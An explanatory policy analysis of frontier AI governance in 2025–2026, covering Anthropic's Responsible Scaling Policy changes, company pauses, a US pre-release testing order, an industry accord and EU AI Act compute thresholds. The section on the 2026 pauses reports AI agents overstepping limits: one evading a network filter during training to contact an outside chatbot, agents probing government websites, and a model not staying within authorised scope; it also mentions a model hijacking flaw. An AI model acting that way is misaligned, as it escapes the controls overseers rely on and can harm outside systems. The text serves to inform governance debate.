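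METR published this comparison in December 2025 and counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. It relied on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced about two months later.

### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic defined the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left those for higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

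The early versions of Anthropic's framework affected how the company worked, and it reported some of its own failures. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It called the risk from these lapses minimal. The new version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

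A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from. Previously, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it took effect in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3 to its models, which gives critics a reason to doubt the rest of the standard.

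The main change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set safeguards for each capability level that would keep the risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

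The current text still contains a narrow duty to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence of a lead will be rare because developers keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

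In exchange, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to disclose more. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that explains the dangers of its models and whether it believes the benefits justify them. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade itself against the goals in it. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model above the threshold for automated research and leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

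### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic's central argument is that safety is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose the advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

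Anthropic gave three further reasons. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold marked a real danger. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the safeguards planned for higher levels might also be impossible for a private company to implement. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

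In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He objects that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He reads the new document as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

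Defenders point out that earlier versions had also allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. They are right about the text, but this does not fully answer the objection. If Anthropic had made the pledge openly conditional on its competitors in 2023, it would have received less praise and probably less trust.

The argument from ambiguity is also weaker than the argument from collective action. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has a reason to be more careful, as Anthropic concluded when it activated ASL-3. Ambiguity explains why Anthropic failed to persuade others, but it does not justify the company releasing itself from a promise. To justify that, Anthropic has to argue that stopping alone would do more harm than good. This may be right, but it depends on how the other developers would respond, which nobody had tested.

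### A threshold that no single model has reached

Nine months later Anthropic announced that it had reached its most demanding threshold, the one for automated AI research. A developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the rate of progress in AI.

In the policy's example of doubling, the computation used for training triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful, so effective computation grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra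 staff or hardware, accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR reviewed a private version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No test could settle a difference between 1.97 and 2 when people also disagreed about how to interpret the data.

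On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on expected acceleration. This rule makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is already finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

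This differs considerably from the model-level governance described in the first section. Anthropic had reached a threshold without identifying any existing model that had crossed it, because the danger lay in how fast the company as a whole was improving its models. A regulator who tested each model before release could easily miss this.

The public also cannot check the decision properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, but it means that the evidence becomes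 less public as the danger grows.

Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is crossed, but it must keep central records of all important AI development and search them with AI for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by employees or by the models themselves. It must also run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report on all this under outside review.

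### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026, and much of what they did went beyond their written obligations.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

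The framework most clearly required the limits on Astra's cyber features, because it demands adequate safeguards for a High or Critical model. The August pause came before the Critical designation, so the stricter duty did not yet formally apply, although OpenAI already suspected that it would, and by late September it did. If an agent could get past the controls on a training run, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI lacked the safeguards it needed for development and had to stop until it had them.

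The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do in three areas of risk, but the company held this model back because of how it behaved. The decision can reasonably be read as consistent with the framework, because safeguards for a Critical model cannot be adequate if the model ignores its limits. On that reading, though, the decision depends more on judgement about the safeguards than on any new capability result. A framework built only on capability thresholds would hardly have covered the problem.

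Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Three months later it delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

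According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

The policy did not require the delay in training. Amodei wrote that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show the clear lead that triggers its duty to wait. Anthropic instead used a part of the policy that lets it pause whenever it considers this appropriate. It had clarified this part in April 2026, after readers of version 3.0 found the wording unclear.

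Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, although safety research can continue. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its competitors had to wait too.

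By mid-November Anthropic had not added any of this to its policy. Zinner found that the latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August Risk Report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Anthropic did change its Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October the company removed a goal it had completed early, an automated method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the outsiders in its reward programme. OpenAI planned a larger revision. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion.

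### Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each. A test of the underlying model's abilities gives a single result for both, but the two products pose different risks because the less restricted version can give help that the other would refuse.

The Responsible Scaling Policy allows for this by listing, among the safeguards for CB-1, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from some classifiers. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to check whether a customer was trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose before adjusting the safeguards, so that the check would compensate for weaker filters.

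A capability threshold therefore sets how much protection a company needs in total, but much of that protection comes from classifiers, customer checks and monitoring outside the model. This lets Anthropic block a new jailbreak without retraining the model, and let a hospital's security team use the model for work that it would refuse an anonymous user. But someone who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers or customer checks, so nearly all the policies METR studied treat weight security as a separate safeguard.

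This arrangement also limits what a regulator can learn from the threshold alone. A company could make the same model considerably riskier by relaxing its customer checks, and the model's capability test results would not change.

### Whether voluntary frameworks can survive competition

Anthropic's own history supports the case against voluntary frameworks. The company, which has perhaps the strongest reputation for caution, promised to stop if it could not make its models safe, then withdrew the promise under competitive pressure. The pressure has since increased. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that it now faces pressure from shareholders for profits. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, but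 a future chief executive could decide otherwise.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, so even a sincere proposal may help keep it in front.

Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. Companies compete not only to build better models but also for employees and customers, some of whom care about safety. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few such conversations those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's anecdote, but other companies' actions give it some support. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months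 of its first policy, and that some companies introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this strategy works best if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race on capabilities too. He also doubts that the best current practices are good enough for spreading them to solve the problem. The history of the policy supports part of his criticism. Competition has spread practices that a company can adopt while its rivals keep developing models, such as classifiers and published reports, but it has not led to a general promise to stop.

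The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the pessimistic view, because they show that companies will sometimes accept delays that no law requires. But most of the pauses followed incidents, or at least came during a summer when there were many. If-then commitments were supposed to make companies act on test results before anything went wrong. A pause after an intrusion is better than none, but it does not show that the thresholds would have worked in time.

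The frameworks have had a more lasting effect on legislation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess their thresholds, and to follow it. Lawmakers probably could not have borrowed these ideas so quickly if companies had not already tried them.

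A legal duty to comply can also give a company reason to promise less. Before SB 53, Anthropic risked its reputation if it broke an ambitious pledge. Now it could also face legal liability for breaking a pledge in the framework that the law requires. Anthropic addresses such requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. This allows its Responsible Scaling Policy to be more ambitious, but regulators may not be able to enforce the company's boldest promises.

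## Voluntary agreements with governments: from the 2023 commitments to the 2026 testing order

Each company writes the promises in its own safety framework, but governments have also persuaded groups of companies to make the same promises together. Since 2024, some developers have also let official testers examine their models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, to make such testing a regular procedure. Developers can show the US government models with advanced hacking skills before other organisations receive them, but they can decline.

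### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased weights against theft, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to research the social risks of AI and to use it against problems such as cancer and climate change.

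The 2023 promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the best of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This was an early capability trigger, a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability, but the companies did not define how to measure overall power. The White House did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

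In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories were a more international group than in 2023 and included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, which was an improvement on 2023, but no outside body had the power to decide whether the framework was good enough or whether the company was following it.

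### How well the companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge against a rubric based on its eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero, though the public could hardly have relied on its promise without a way to check it.

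The Seoul pledge led to more safety frameworks, but they were poor by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. These results suggest that a company could satisfy the pledge with a weak framework. They do not measure how well companies kept the pledge, because the criteria were stricter than the pledge itself.

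Both studies describe the situation in 2025, and at least one framework has changed a great deal since. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop models whose risks a company cannot contain. But the Seoul signatories had not set up any body that could rule on whether the withdrawal was consistent with the commitment.

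### Early testing agreements

Unlike a pledge, testing gives a government direct evidence about a model. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and competition.

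The institute published some of its early results with AISI, its British counterpart. In December 2024 it reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. The agreements also helped companies fix flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method for misleading the model could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

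In the same month, CAISI published a long and critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It did not need an agreement because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. To test an American company's unreleased model, CAISI depends on the company for access, and much of what it learns is commercially sensitive.

In May 2026 several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The newspaper's earlier report, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, says concern among Trump's technology advisers about Claude Mythos had sped up the push for oversight.

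### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a procedure that covers only one danger, hacking. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

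A developer can start the procedure by asking the government whether a model under development meets this definition. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the director of CISA. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI has no role of its own, although it had the most experience testing unreleased models for the government. NIST, its parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the three must consult.

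If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That release may come much earlier than the public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the 30 days. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was released only to selected partners, on 7 April 2026. If the order had already been in force, the 30 days would have begun on 8 March at the earliest. By then Anthropic's own staff would have been using an early version for 12 days.

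Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). A shorter period delays a company's sales less but gives testers less time for elicitation, and lack of time was already a problem in the tests of Mythos Preview.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't list partners or set detailed criteria for choosing them. Sharing the choice partly addresses the complaint that Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose its own partners, gave the company too much power. But as an analysis on Mondaq points out, it also gives the government a role in deciding who gets a powerful model first.

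The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Trump's stated reason is that the administration does not want to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. A company can decline to take part in testing, or take part and then release its model whatever the testers find, whereas a licensing system would let the government refuse permission for the release.

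However, this clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, and the government used one of those powers in the same month. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Anthropic could make them available again only after working with officials to strengthen their security.

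### The unpublished framework

The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers for how access would work in practice. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

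The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them. The public therefore knows about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These conditions add to the order's definition, which is based only on a model's cyber abilities. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once a developer has released them. The next day, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that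 the administration was considering whether to include open models.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have less access during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, at least for 30 days, which few other governance measures do.

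Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, and AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview showed how much a model can change late in development. But the government then sees the model after the company has been using it internally for some time. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion in July was unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the harm.

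Various officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but it is unclear who decides what to do after a worrying result.

### Reviews in practice

Government reviews began before the framework existed. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model. OpenAI had said in June that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

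The best-known review since August is that of GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the company had voluntarily taken part in the process, which he called productive. He did not disclose what the officials had tested, what they had found or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result. AISI, by contrast, published the results of its own behaviour test of Astra in September.

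The American review may also be making AISI's work harder. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners abroad. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

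Security officials have a reasonable case for fixing American systems first. But AISI regularly publishes results and the American reviewers apparently do not, so any delay at AISI also reduces what the public can learn about a model before its release. The request did not completely end AISI's access, since AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

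### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed a one-page agreement that returned to the voluntary approach of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one. The agreement's name comes from another order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

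The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

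Unlike the June order, the Accord covers monitoring during training. It also provides a stronger check on companies than the 2023 and 2024 pledges, because each company must bring in an outside auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. The Accord carries no legal penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

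Work on the Accord has since begun. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which gives it until about 1 February 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns.

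By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

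The Accord may gain some legal force indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then hold a company to that standard after an accident. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that promised an audit and did not carry it out could face a similar accusation.

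### Measuring capability instead of compute

The June order covers models based on what they can do, whereas most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold, at least as a first screen.

A capability trigger measures the danger itself, or something much closer to it than compute. It could have separated Chinchilla from the weaker Gopher, which a compute threshold could not. It can also catch a smaller model specialised for hacking. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber may be an example, since Flash models are Google's smaller, faster models. Google shared it voluntarily, but a rule covering only the largest training runs might well have missed it.

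The main disadvantage of relying on capability tests is that they come late. A law based on compute can require security measures before a training run begins, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. By the time a model is tested, its weights are on the company's servers, where a spy could steal them, and employees may already be using it. Testing unfinished versions during training would help, but the August framework reportedly encourages companies to wait until the model is nearly ready.

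A capability trigger also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Under the June order, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. Officials could add more benchmarks, but the biology trials described earlier were slow and often inconclusive. Compute is a crude measure, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous.

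Even within cybersecurity, a score depends on elicitation, so a threshold based on a test like The Last Ones would cover more models if the testers allowed more tokens. The order provides a way to classify models under development but no procedure for reconsidering a released model that a better scaffold has made more capable. It therefore still assumes that officials can learn most of what matters about a model shortly before its release.

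Secrecy makes these weaknesses harder to judge. A company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and independent researchers cannot check whether the benchmark gets the best performance out of a model. There are good reasons to classify a hacking benchmark's tasks. If they were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Publishing them could also reveal how the NSA attacks foreign networks. But these reasons apply mainly to the tasks, so the government could still describe the threshold in general terms, as OpenAI does for its Critical level.

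### The arguments over voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary agreements mainly argue that governments can make and change them quickly. The agencies designed the June framework in 60 days, while Congress still has not passed a basic law on frontier AI. Altman, who asked for one in 2023, attributes this partly to how fast the technology is changing. Some people involved in the August meetings similarly defended the lack of detailed guidance, telling The Daily Signal that the framework would evolve with the technology. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the Accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to audits and internal controls.

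Voluntary cooperation can also be useful because a company may be more open with testers who help it than with inspectors who might fine it. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without any power to compel OpenAI, and OpenAI had strong reasons to fix them.

Many critics think the order is too weak. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. They have a point, because the developers that worry regulators most, careless companies and foreign ones, can stay out of a voluntary review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who says the framework relies on companies that want to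 be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

Other critics worry instead that participation isn't truly voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 support this argument, since they showed that the government could take a model off the market without a licensing law. War Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on military uses of its models. After that, other developers may not feel free to refuse a review.

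Both criticisms can be right, because a company's willingness to take part depends on how much it needs the government's goodwill. Large American developers want federal contracts and freedom to export, so they will probably continue to take part, even if the order does not require it. A company that sells nothing to the government and publishes its weights has much less to lose by refusing. But no public evidence shows that officials have used the reviews to punish or favour anyone, and the export controls came from separate legal powers.

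A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and usually a right of appeal. Under the current system, if officials pressed a company to delay a model, the company would have no public standard to cite, and the public could not tell whether the officials had acted for security or political reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency take over.

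Secrecy may also distort competition. The market leaders that commented on the draft know more about the rules than smaller rivals that officials did not invite. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Excluding open models spares their developers a delay of up to 30 days, but some of these developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

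## The EU AI Act: duties triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law, so developers cannot opt out as they can with the American testing order. It also has a published threshold for extra duties. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model is among the most capable in the world, and the developer takes on those duties unless it can show otherwise.

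The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They fall on the provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office and set out its interpretation of them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when enforcing it.

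### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more compute than this and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count, even at 10^24 FLOP, but an unusually versatile model below the threshold would still count. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

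The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk when the danger comes specifically from its "high-impact capabilities" and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can measure these before a model exists, so the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

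A provider must estimate its training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The notification gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, since later training may raise it above the threshold.

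The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and needs evidence that clearly calls the presumption into question, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to refuse, the provider may see a draft of the decision and respond, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. Critics of the secret American framework want this sort of procedure. A provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

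A company cannot escape classification at this stage by promising good safeguards, because the underlying model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. For example, Anthropic could not argue that Claude Fable 5.1 falls outside the rules because it has stricter safeguards than Claude Mythos 5.1, which uses the same model.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* gives the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the types of input and output as examples, and the annex also includes benchmark results and the number of users.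 The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model the count takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses

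6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold but still below the 10^26 FLOP that California uses.

The formula needs some care with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Applied unchanged to a mixture of experts, it would count operations that never took place. The Commission's more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which suggests using only the active parameters, those that process a given token. A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches the threshold at

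D = 10^25 / (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

or about 34 trillion tokens. If the same model had a trillion parameters in total and its provider used that number by mistake, it would appear to cross the line after only 1.7 trillion.

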